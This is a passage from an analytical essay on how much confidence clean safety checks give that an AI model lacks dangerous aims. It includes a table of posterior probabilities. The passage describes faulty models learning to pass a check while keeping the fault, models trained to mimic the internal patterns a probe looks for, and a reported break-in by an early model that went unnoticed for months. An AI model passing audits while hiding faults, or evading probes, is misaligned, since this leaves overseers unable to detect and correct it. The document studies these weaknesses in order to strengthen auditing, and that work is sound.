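Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview gives an example of a reasoned prior. Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had consistently pursued dangerous aims, it would have seen warning signs once people used them widely. It saw none, so it concludes that its way of developing models probably doesn't tend to produce such aims. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability than previous releases.

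But the absence of warnings is also a clean result, and its miss rate depends on who was looking. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 doesn't refute the argument, because it wasn't a sign of hidden goals, but it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for months.

The guess matters less if the developer publishes the strength of the checks separately, because readers can then start from their own prior. The table uses the three checks from the release example.

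| Prior | Three clean checks, no blind spot | Three clean checks, 20% blind spot | Floor under repetition, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 7.3% | 4.8% |

Given the blind spot, anyone whose prior is above roughly 1.6% should refuse to clear the model at a threshold of 0.5%. People who start at 5% and at 20% should therefore make the same decision, even though they disagree about the risk. Someone who starts at 1% would clear the model, so their dispute with the others is about the prior. Leaving the prior out of the report would not resolve that dispute, because a developer who clears the model on this evidence and at this threshold is still assuming a prior below roughly 1.6%. The parties can look for a stronger check or choose a restriction that both would accept.

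### Checks tuned to pass

A published threshold gives a developer a target. Suppose a developer trains on the findings of check A from the release example, and half of the faulty models that the check would have caught learn to pass while keeping the fault. The miss rate rises from 40% to 70%, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.44 to 0.78. With a 5% prior, the probability of a fault after a clean result is now 3.9% instead of 2.3%, although the check's report looks the same.

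Checks on a model's internals have the same weakness. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce the internal pattern a probe detects, even if that pattern has nothing to do with how the model behaves in use. A developer can also skew the calculation by choosing a favorable prior or planting only faults that its own check can easily detect.

Giving up thresholds would not solve this, because a developer with no threshold can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. A better defence is to publish the fault, the threshold and the required miss rate, but keep the test cases and planted faults secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures, and want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They write that their highest level of assurance, at which auditors could rule out significant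 deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

Audits become less secret as developers learn from each failed one. Once a developer has trained on a check's findings, the check's old miss rate no longer applies. Someone outside the training team has to measure it again on faults the team has never seen.
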